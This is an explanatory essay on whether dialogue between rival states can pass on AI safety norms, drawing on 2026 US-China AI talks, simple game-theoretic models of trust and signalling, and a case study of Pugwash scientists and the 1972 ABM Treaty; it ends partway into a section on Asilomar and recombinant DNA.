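# Can dialogue and engagement pass AI safety norms to rival states?

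## What passing on a safety norm means, and when talk can do it

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test, guard or use a dangerous technology. Rival states have tried to pass such norms to one another since the Cold War by persuading each other's scientists, exchanging researchers, handing over safety equipment, opening trade, bargaining under threat and setting up crisis lines. Scholars of international relations have long argued about how far these efforts change what the other state does, rather than what its diplomats sign.

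The argument now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, but in 2026 they agreed to talk about its dangers. They plan to exchange testing methods and open a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After a summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

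People who have worked on such talks disagree about their worth. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, expects little from them. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire's paper, grants that a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations, but considers an effective agreement out of reach as long as Beijing thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking a deal. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel calls talking the first step. Kimmel would start with an easy exchange of information about dangers both governments fear, such as private groups using AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

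Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial expert talks to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, while the unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. We can't generalise from thirteen people found through one diplomat's contacts and referrals, but the gap is suggestive because the more pessimistic group had negotiated for a government. American politicians also disagree, and not along party lines. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the Republican senator James Lankford favoured a dialogue, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal worried that it would lead to theft of intellectual property.

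### Four levels of adoption

Specifying what counts as adopting a norm reduces some of this disagreement. A state can endorse the norm's wording, write it into its own rules, follow it in practice, or let others check its compliance.

One safety norm is that developers should test every frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and hold back any model that fails. A state endorses the norm in words when its president signs a statement supporting such tests. It writes the norm into its rules when a ministry requires the test before release. It follows the norm in practice when laboratories run the test honestly and delay a product they had hoped to sell. It lets others check when foreign experts may see the results or repeat the test on the same model. This last level is called verification, which means ways for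 one side to check what the other actually does.

Each level demands more of a state than the one before. Signing a document takes little time, delaying a product costs money, and allowing an inspection may expose secrets. Outsiders can mostly observe only words and rules, although most of the safety comes from practice. A state also doesn't have to go through the levels in order. It can quietly copy a rival's precaution while publicly denying that it needs one.

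Governments also agree on confidence-building measures, modest steps such as a notice or a visit that are meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals. One example is the incident channel, the line of communication for AI incidents that the US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. Such a line does not make any model safer by itself, and it can go unused. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to call on a crisis telephone link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

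None of this assumes that the United States has the norms and China lacks them. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Mythos is a model by the American company Anthropic) reported that many Chinese experts believe their country already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI rules, while the US lacks even a basic federal framework. Some of them ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety.

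Diplomats call talks between officials Track I, talks between private experts Track II, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5. Officials can commit a government but usually arrive with instructions, while private experts can discuss ideas more freely but can't commit a government. A Track II idea therefore becomes policy only if someone takes it to the people who decide. The people who do this often belong to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and who advise governments. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, adds that the members of such a network also share values, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted.

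### How to tell whether talks worked

Governments tend to open talks when relations are already improving and to break them off when relations sour. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as Kimmel notes. Years with a lot of dialogue will therefore look calmer than years without it, even if the dialogue has no effect.

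The bias can also run the other way, because frightened governments start talking too. McGuire argues that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and then two agreements within nine months. On that reading, fear produced the agreements and the negotiators only put them in writing. Nobody can assign summits at random or observe what the same two states would have done without their talks.

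That leaves the close study of single cases, with four checks.

1. Did the change follow the contact? A rule that officials drafted before the first meeting cannot have come from the meeting. This check is good at ruling influence out and poor at ruling it in, since a great deal else will have happened in the same years.
2. Did the participants reach decision-makers? There should be a traceable path, such as a memo, a seat on a commission or a friendship with a minister. Without one, a changed mind at a conference remains a changed mind at a conference.
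3. Does the new policy carry the content of the talks? A general turn toward caution could come from anywhere. A particular argument or technical design that was unfamiliar in the country before, and then turns up in its policy, is much harder to explain away.
4. Do rival explanations fail? A state may adopt a precaution because it had an accident of its own, ran short of money, changed leaders, or employs experts who reached the same conclusion unaided.

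Even if a case passes all four, we cannot measure the size of the effect from it. The recorded cases probably make dialogue look more effective than it is, because participants have an interest in remembering their own talks as important, and writers return to the famous successes more often than to the dialogues that led nowhere.

### Three kinds of norm, in one game

Norms differ in how much a state stands to lose if it follows them and others don't, and this largely determines what talk can do. Stephen Krasner, whom Adler quotes, described international regimes as sets of principles, norms and rules "around which actors' expectations converge". A small game shows when expectations matter.

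Two states each choose whether to restrain, meaning follow the norm, or to race, meaning ignore it. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. A state that restrains while its rival races gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter. Whether talk can pass on the norm depends on the remaining payoff, which is what a state gets by racing while its rival restrains. A state's confidence in its rival, *p*, is the probability it assigns to the rival restraining.

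Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds 2/3. This is a reciprocal norm, which a state prefers to follow if it expects its rival to do the same. Two states that would both rather restrain can still end up racing if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to restrain. Raising that estimate to 70 percent would lead both to restrain, and talk might be able to raise it.

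Now suppose racing alone pays 5. Racing then yields 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every level of confidence. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, so sincere reassurance doesn't help. Each side gains by breaking the norm while the other keeps it, so the norm holds only if breaches are detected and answered.

The norm can still hold if the rival is likely enough to detect a breach. Suppose the rival catches a breach with probability *d* and responds by racing again, which cuts the payoff from the breach to 2. Racing alone then yields 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *d* exceeds 1/3. Above that threshold, costly restraint works like a reciprocal norm, and a state's confidence that its rival will hold back matters again. The state needs confidence of at least 2/(1 + 3*d*), which is 0.8 if the rival catches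 half of all breaches and 0.5 if it catches them all. Better inspection and greater trust can therefore partly substitute for each other, but when *d* is below 1/3, no amount of trust is enough.

A self-protective norm benefits the state that adopts it whatever its rival does. The usual example is a lock against unauthorised launch, which protects a government from its own rogue officers. In the game, restraining alone would be worth 3 instead of 0, with racing alone back at 3. Restraint would then be better by exactly 1, however confident the state is that its rival will restrain itself. Ignorance, expense or habit may still keep a state from adopting such a norm. Talk can help because one state can tell the other that the technique exists and how it works. Trust matters only because the rival may be suspicious of the offer.

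| Kind of norm | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race | Restraint is best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protective | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | always |
| Reciprocal | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | *p* is above 2/3 |
| Costly restraint, no detection | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | never |
| Costly restraint, half of breaches caught | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | *p* is above 0.8 |

The reciprocal case is a stag hunt, a game named for Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but are each tempted to chase a passing rabbit. When restraint puts a state at a disadvantage and violations can't be detected, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses both games to explain why states that only want to be left alone so often arm against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make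 others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy threatened every country with a coast or colonies. Each side's fear that the other might be aggressive is enough to start an arms spiral, even if neither is.

Jervis's remedies change the numbers in the table. A state can raise the gains from joint restraint, lower the temptation to exploit, or reduce the harm from being exploited. Reducing that harm lets a state restrain itself with less confidence that the other side will do the same. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0 in the reciprocal game, the confidence needed would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought, for this reason, that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones works in a similar way,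 because a betrayal at any single step does little harm. Inspection also helps, though it can reveal only what a state is doing now, and no leader can bind a successor.

McGuire's position translates fairly directly into game terms. McGuire argues that limits on AI would require a sacrifice from China and that nobody could verify them at present, so Washington should change the payoffs by tightening export controls until Beijing fears both the American lead and American reprisal. Jervis gives a reason for caution, arguing that unless a state can make deadlock the worst outcome for the other side, coercion will probably fail in the short run and may in the long run convince the other side that it faces an aggressor. Yet McGuire also accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping AI-made biological weapons out of private hands, which is where Kimmel wants to start. McGuire and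 Kimmel differ largely over which game a given norm belongs to.

### What cheap talk can do

Cheap talk means statements that take no sacrifice to make and bind no one. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that such statements can still be informative when the speaker's interests line up with telling the truth. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, her claim to high ability carries no information.

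Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case, taken from earlier work by Crawford and Sobel. When Sally wants to seem only somewhat better than she is, a precise claim is not credible, but a vague one can be, because the only available exaggeration would make her seem better than she wants to. This is a small point in favour of the vague language of communiqués. If a government wants its laboratories to look a little safer than they are, its rival cannot trust it on an exact accident rate, but might reasonably believe it when it distinguishes a serious incident from a minor one.

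Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about intentions. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has good reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when said to a friend the speaker wants to dine with.

When the norm is a costly restraint and violations can't be detected, the promise "We will restrain" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. The speaker has no reason to follow through, and wants the rival to believe the promise whatever the speaker plans. When the norm is reciprocal, the promise is self-committing, because a state that expects restraint prefers to restrain. But it is still not self-signalling, because a state that intends to race also wants its rival to restrain, which would give it a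 payoff of 3 instead of 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a stag hunt with this structure that such promises give the listener no information. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of this argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They point to a related case, in which antitrust law forbids competitors to discuss prices, and note that experiments generally support the concern that such talk helps competitors collude.

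Penalties for breaking a promise can also answer Aumann's objection in practice. If a state that breaks its word ends up worse off than if both had raced from the start (below 2 in the game), it no longer gains by being falsely believed, so its promise becomes informative. Penalties therefore make honest promises easier to believe as well as discouraging cheating.

### What a signal has to cost

A state can also show its intentions through a costly signal, which is an action that an ill-intentioned state would not take. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such signals can reassure only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation.

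Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a numerical version of Kydd's model. Two states meet twice, usually with lower stakes the first time. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Either kind loses 1 when the other exploits it and gets 0 when neither cooperates. Neither state knows which kind it faces.

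Suppose each side puts the chance that the other is benign at one in four. A hostile state that fakes cooperation in the first meeting gives up 1 per unit at stake there. In return, it gets a one-in-four chance to exploit a trusting partner later and gain 2 per unit at stake then, for an expected gain of 0.5. Faking is therefore no longer worthwhile once the first stakes exceed half of the later ones. A benign state that cooperates in the first meeting expects to lose 0.5 per unit at stake, because the other side is probably hostile, but it gets a one-in-four chance of lasting cooperation, also worth 0.5 per unit at stake later. It will cooperate as long as the first stakes are no larger than the later ones. When the first stakes fall between these two limits, only benign states cooperate, so cooperation identifies them.

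Kydd finds that such a window exists however low trust is, but it narrows as trust falls. With trust at one in ten, the same arithmetic puts the first stakes between 20 and 25 percent of the later ones, and real negotiators would have to hit that range without knowing each other's payoffs. A smaller first step would not distinguish a benign state from a hostile one, since both would take it, and a larger one would deter benign states.

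Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Benign players recognized each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicted. But the effect was much smaller than the theory implies, and benign pairs still often competed needlessly. Low initial trust also hurt cooperation substantially, although the model predicts that it should not. Yoder and Haynes take this as partial support for the offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. Laboratory players have no intelligence services and no history together, so the size of the effect may not carry over to governments. Still, the direction of the results is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one well-chosen gesture will settle doubts between Washington and Beijing.

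Both governments already face complaints of this kind. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers argue that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would first strengthen its domestic rules instead of racing ahead at full speed. In the terms used here, they consider American warnings cheap talk and are asking for a costly signal. McGuire has similar doubts about Chinese promises, based on China's record on arms control.

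### What the game leaves out

The model treats each state as a single player. Real states contain ministries, armed services, companies and scientists who want different things, and contact with a rival can strengthen some of them against others. A foreign argument may give a cautious minority the case it lacked, but it may also let opponents dismiss that minority as speaking for the rival. The people who sign an agreement are often not the people who would have to carry it out, which is one reason that what states do comes to differ from what they say.

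The two sides may also disagree about what they are discussing. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Kimmel warns that shared words can hide this kind of disagreement. "Secure and controllable" AI, for example, may mean AI that protects its users or AI that protects a country's own industry from foreign threats. If each side understands the phrase differently, agreeing on it gives neither a reason to expect any particular behavior from the other.

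The game's largest omission is persuasion. Its payoffs are fixed and known, so talk can only shift beliefs about what the rival will do. But the payoffs are themselves beliefs about how likely an accident is, or whether a lead in the technology could ever be turned into a political gain. A state that learns that racing is more dangerous than it had thought may lower its payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3, which turns a costly restraint into a reciprocal norm without any inspector or penalty. There is a lot of room for such persuasion with untried technologies, because nobody has the experience that would settle the matter. Adler argues that because no nuclear war had taken place, leaders had to rely on experts' theories about one. On Adler's account, the ideas of an American group of arms-control thinkers spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between Soviet and American scientists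 at venues such as the Pugwash conferences, and ended up in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

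## Persuading the scientists who advise a rival's leaders: Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the fishing village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists, including four from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The scientists came from ten countries. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting two years earlier in a manifesto against the hydrogen bomb, and the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton hosted and paid for it. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the founders' aims as influencing governments, keeping scientists in touch with one another and educating the public. Participants came by invitation and as individuals, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

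The founders also claimed that scientists could put national loyalties aside during discussions. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call this a myth because delegates kept posturing along national lines. But they think the project needed the myth, because it gave people from hostile countries a reason to meet and a basis for trust.

A large conference like Pugwash is a poor place to admit a change of mind, and a smaller US–Soviet study group grew up alongside it. Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces the idea for the group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the American side from 1963 with Ford Foundation money, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured the academy's cooperation. According to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of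 Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers, the group first met off the record for two weeks in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and missile defence was among its subjects. It met again in Moscow in 1965. Members then relied mostly on Pugwash, apart from three days of talks in Moscow in December 1967, until regular bilateral meetings resumed in 1969. The last meeting was in 1975.

### Why a shield could leave both sides less safe

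An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy incoming warheads. A group of American scientists came to think that these systems, though they sound harmless, were dangerous for two reasons.

One was arms-race stability. As an invented example, suppose a country aims 1,000 warheads at a rival, and the rival builds 500 interceptors that each stop a warhead four times out of five. On average, the interceptors stop 400 warheads. The attacker can restore the old threat by adding 400 more, because the rival has no interceptors left to fire at them. The defender therefore spends less than the attacker only if an interceptor costs less than four-fifths as much as a warhead, and the attacker can lower that threshold by using decoys or putting several warheads on one missile. If the defender can't keep its costs below the attacker's, both countries end up with more weapons but are no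 safer.

The other was crisis stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy nine-tenths of the victim's. Without defences, a country that strikes first can expect 100 warheads in return, which is enough to deter it. If each side also has 100 of the same interceptors, they stop 80 of the 100 retaliating warheads, so the striker faces only 20. They hardly help against a full attack, since 920 of the 1,000 warheads still get through. The interceptors therefore help the side that strikes first far more than the side that waits, and in a crisis each government would know that the other had made the same calculation.

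Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, took this reasoning further at the Moscow talks of December 1967. The American minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, record him suggesting that one or two hundred rockets on each side would be enough to deter an attack, and warning that missile defences would be extremely unsettling at that level. He said defences might be reassuring only if both sides gave up their missiles altogether, as a guard against a few hidden weapons.

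The Soviets found it strange that a government should deliberately leave its own cities open to attack so that its rival would feel secure. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and a defence that weakened American retaliation made sense under that plan. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, also raised a moral objection at a press conference in London in February 1967, arguing that missile defences save lives instead of taking them.

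The Soviet scientists who came to Pugwash did not start out much closer to the American view. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Moscow archives, writes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that they did not initially accept deterrence by mutual destruction, and that their American counterparts worked hard to persuade them.

In terms of the previous section's game, the American scientists were trying to lower the payoff from racing alone, because a shield gains a state much less if its rival responds by adding warheads or becoming readier to fire early.

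### From American scientists to Soviet ones

The evidence for the first link in the chain is strong, since nobody seriously disputes where the argument came from. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* traces it to a network of American physicists, economists and strategists who had worked on defence problems in the 1950s. Wiesner's conversion was typical. As staff director of a study of nuclear defence for the Eisenhower administration, he concluded that no feasible effort could protect the American people in a global nuclear war.

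Adler describes this network as a coalition of factions that shared some common ground against rivals at home, and it did not speak for the whole United States. In September 1967 Washington announced that it would build a light ABM system, mainly against China. Three months later Jack Ruina, one of the American scientists in Moscow, had to explain the decision to the Soviet participants. He told them that American opponents of missile defence found it hard to make their case while the Soviet Union might build its own system; these opponents needed Soviet restraint partly to win an argument in Washington.

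The evidence for the second link, from American to Soviet scientists, is good for one man, Millionshchikov, but thinner for the others. In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defences. Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was apparently very sceptical, though accounts vary. Later that year, after informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic to the argument. Two Americans who met him before and after the change credited those meetings.

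Soviet scientists later gave a similar account. After President Reagan proposed a new missile shield in 1983, a group of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. In Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the federation's then chairman recalls that they credited American physicists with helping to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and would stimulate an arms race. The Soviet scientists had a reason to flatter the Americans, since they hoped for allies against Reagan's plan. Their letter is still some evidence of persuasion, because it matches what the American scientists remembered.

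The minutes of December 1967 are better evidence than anyone's memory, although an American wrote them. The Soviet side put on the agenda the question of how to reduce ABM systems and keep them "thin". Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, asked whether missile defences had led the Americans to put several warheads on each missile. George Rathjens replied that they had, and that this was perhaps an overreaction. The Americans had long praised their Polaris submarines because an enemy could not destroy them in a first strike, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked whether the same reasoning applied to Soviet mobile missiles. Rathjens answered that submarines were easier to count. By this time the Soviet participants had clearly mastered the American way of reasoning about deterrence, whether or not they had learned all of it from these colleagues.

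The Soviets also persuaded the Americans. The historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he recalled they had not done at Udaipur. Wiesner acknowledged that the Soviets had been saying for some time that the two belonged together. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on offensive missiles alongside the treaty on defences. The bargain therefore owed something to a Soviet idea as well as an American one, which people overlook when they describe the Americans as simply teaching the Soviets.

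### From Soviet scientists to the Kremlin

Few unofficial contacts have had better access to a rival's leaders than these. In October 1967 Doty wrote to the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that Millionshchikov seemed to have top-level political clearance to resume the talks (National Security Archive, 1967). Doty had heard that Kosygin had approved the idea. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet academy, was to give the visitors lunch. The political leadership respected Keldysh, who is known to have argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting about offensive forces.

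In December 1967, several more Soviet observers, including General A. A. Gryzlov, sat at the back of the room, presumably to report on the discussion, and took no part in it.

Some participants soon became officials. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the 1972 agreements. Henry Kissinger sat on the American side as a Harvard professor, and National Security Archive biographies list him as a White House consultant at the time. He became national security adviser in January 1969 and ran the secret channel that helped conclude the agreements. Doty told the Soviets that the American group had good contacts in government and held views close to the administration's, so a Soviet listener could fairly treat the visitors as a guide to what Washington might accept.

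Historians have found very little evidence that any of these scientists put the case against missile defences directly to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, or to the commission that handled arms control. Soviet secrecy makes this gap unsurprising, but we can't assume that they did. One of the most useful documents Evangelista found in Moscow is a report that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972 on fifteen years of Pugwash. Its purpose was to justify continued state support, so it is hardly impartial. For the third link, then, there is strong evidence that the scientists had opportunities to make the case, but only weak evidence of what they did with them.

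The fourth link is the decision in Moscow, and the timing weakens the case for it. Millionshchikov softened in 1964, but Kosygin rejected the argument when McNamara put it to him in person at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, did not announce until June 1968 that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969.

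In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Two years later they cut the limit to one site each. They relied on their own satellites to check compliance, since the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors.

Soviet officials gave strategic reasons for these limits that resembled the American ones, as we would expect if the scientists had influenced them. But negotiators also borrow the other side's vocabulary to get a deal, and Soviet leaders could have learned it from American officials, as at Glassboro, where the US defence secretary explained the reasoning to them. PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024) dates the start of the dialogue on missile defence to 1964, the same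 year the scientists' study group first met.

Scholars disagree about how much influence these scientists had. Kubbig credits the Americans in Pugwash and the study group with a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, argues more broadly that networks of scientists and activists were at times crucial to Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly.

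Newer archival work has not settled the matter. Many of the relevant records are still classified, and most of the studies that Kraft and Sachse collected in 2020 cover 1955 to 1965, before Moscow made its decision. Kraft and Sachse still call Pugwash's influence on governments a "thorny question".

### Other reasons Moscow had to sign

The Soviet Union may have accepted a ban on large missile defences because its own did not work well. It had been building defences around Moscow since the early 1960s and ended up with 64 interceptors, fewer than it had planned. If Brezhnev's technical advisers had all lost hope of an effective shield, leaders who wanted some arms control success with Washington could get it by giving up almost nothing. Evangelista thinks there was still a good deal of optimism in Moscow about the technology. We can't tell from the available evidence which is right, but it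 matters a great deal, because the more optimism there was, the more the leaders needed a reason to give the weapon up.

This explanation overlaps with the persuasion story. Half of what the American physicists had been telling their Soviet colleagues was that an attacker could defeat interceptors with fairly simple countermeasures. A Soviet adviser who thought the system futile in 1969 may have learned that from a failed test, from an American, or both.

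But Soviet scientists could also see the case for limiting missile defences on their own. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had never attended a Pugwash conference, wrote to the leadership urging it to accept the American offer of a joint halt to missile defences. His letter shows that the idea reached the Kremlin by more than one route, but Sakharov was unusually independent, so it doesn't show that Millionshchikov would have reached the same view unaided.

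The timing fits American pressure better than persuasion. Gromyko made his announcement on 27 June 1968, three days after the US Senate voted to keep funding an American ABM system. Until the United States began building its own system, the Soviet Union could hope to be the only side with missile defences. After that, the realistic options were that both sides would have them or that neither would have much, and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear competing with a richer country in electronics and radar.

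Pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because an American missile shield would worry Moscow only if it threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate, and that concern was part of the scientists' argument. Pressure and persuasion were hard to tell apart in the scientists' conversations. When Rathjens told Shchukin that multiple warheads were the American response to Soviet defences, his remark both illustrated the arms-race argument and served as a warning.

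Another explanation is that the Soviet Union was approaching parity in missiles. Doty observed in December 1967 that American missile numbers had levelled off while the Soviet Union was expanding rapidly. A country about to catch up has an interest in talks that recognise it as an equal, and in stopping the country ahead from cancelling its gains with missile defences. This explains much of why Moscow was willing to negotiate at the end of the 1960s and not before. It explains the treaty's terms less well, because equally strong defences would also have been parity, and the treaty instead left both countries almost undefended.

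Soviet leaders probably had enough reasons to want some agreement without scientists' advice. The scientists most plausibly influenced what the agreement covered. By the time a deal became attractive, some of the country's most respected physicists could explain why giving up a defensive weapon might make the Soviet Union safer, and one of their circle could help negotiate the terms. Their contribution was real, but nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed without it.

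### After the signature

The treaty probably did less to stabilise the arms race than its supporters had predicted. Neither side was close to a defence against a full attack in 1972, so the ban prevented little in the short term, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly anyway. The larger benefit may have been political, since the 1972 agreements were the first of their kind between the two countries and made later ones easier.

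Persuading scientists and leaders did not ensure that the rest of the Soviet state complied. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that Moscow would dismantle the radar, and then admitted that it violated the treaty. Planners had apparently chosen the site, despite the treaty, because it was cheaper.

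American scientists had worked out the argument behind the norm, but the norm weakened in the United States as governments changed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration adopted what it called a broad interpretation of the treaty, which would have allowed tests of missile defences in space, while the Soviets wanted to keep such research in the laboratory. According to PIR Center's account, the two countries had by then swapped the positions they held in 1964. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty lapsed the following June. A commentator in POGO's *Withdrawal of United States from ABM Treaty* describes a struggle inside the Bush administration between unilateralists such as Vice-President Dick Cheney and officials more inclined to cooperate, such as Secretary of State Colin Powell.

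Pugwash often had no effect on policy. Evangelista's chapters on the Brezhnev years describe success with the ABM Treaty but failure on nuclear testing and on cuts to the Soviet army. This is probably the most useful comparison in the literature. The leadership and much of the scientific network were the same in each case, so having the right people involved was evidently not enough.

The Soviet state also decided who could attend. In January 1960 the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation to a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. *Party, Peers, Publicity*, Fabian Lüscher's study of the early Soviet Pugwash group, describes its members' overlapping loyalties to the party and to their scientific peers, at a time when the party was using disarmament for propaganda. By the 1970s Sakharov was a dissident and entirely outside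 the group. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a letter he wrote in 1982 criticising Soviet science diplomacy never reached the anniversary meeting it was meant for, and arrived in the West only months later.

In the early 1960s the US State Department also imposed limits, forbidding members of one government advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

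### What made the argument travel

The party's close supervision of the Soviet delegates also gave them influence, because it meant that the party paid attention to them. In 1967, the leadership noticed when a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military man openly disagreed about missile defence at a conference. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) reports that after 1989, once the Soviet system had opened up, advocates of disarmament could promote their policies more freely but had less success in getting them carried out. A closed state gives outsiders few people to talk to, but those few may have direct access to the people who decide. A dialogue whose participants lack such access will probably achieve much less, however good the conversation is.

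Private contact also had to be repeated. Millionshchikov changed his position over several months of smaller meetings, not in front of the full conference at Udaipur. In those meetings, the Americans could find out what they had failed to explain in their first presentation. The contacts did not need a friendly political climate. In December 1967 Kapitsa called the Vietnam war a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an agreement on arms while it went on. Six months later, with the war still being fought, Gromyko offered talks. Doty regretted, however, that the group had lost close touch over the previous three years, and thought the two sides might have come to see the strategic balance differently as a result.

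The content of the argument probably mattered most. The Americans argued that a Soviet shield would bring more American warheads down on Soviet cities, without asking their colleagues to trust the United States or make a sacrifice for peace. A Soviet academician could repeat this to a general without sounding like a spokesman for the other side. A complete ban on nuclear tests or a smaller army was harder to present as serving Soviet interests.

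The argument could also persuade the Soviets despite considerable suspicion of the Americans, because a Soviet physicist could calculate whether a decoy would fool a radar. Moscow had no similar way to test an American statement of good intentions.

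## Exchanges between biologists during the secret Soviet weapons programme

The safety norm that American and Soviet biologists had to share in the 1970s at first concerned laboratory accidents rather than weapons. Scientists had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him about putting such DNA into bacteria that live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces how such worries led to a voluntary halt to some experiments, and then to a meeting of about 150 molecular biologists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to settle the terms for resuming them.

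The biologists adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Alexander Baev, a leading Soviet molecular biologist, headed his country's delegation, according to a photograph caption at the National Library of Medicine.

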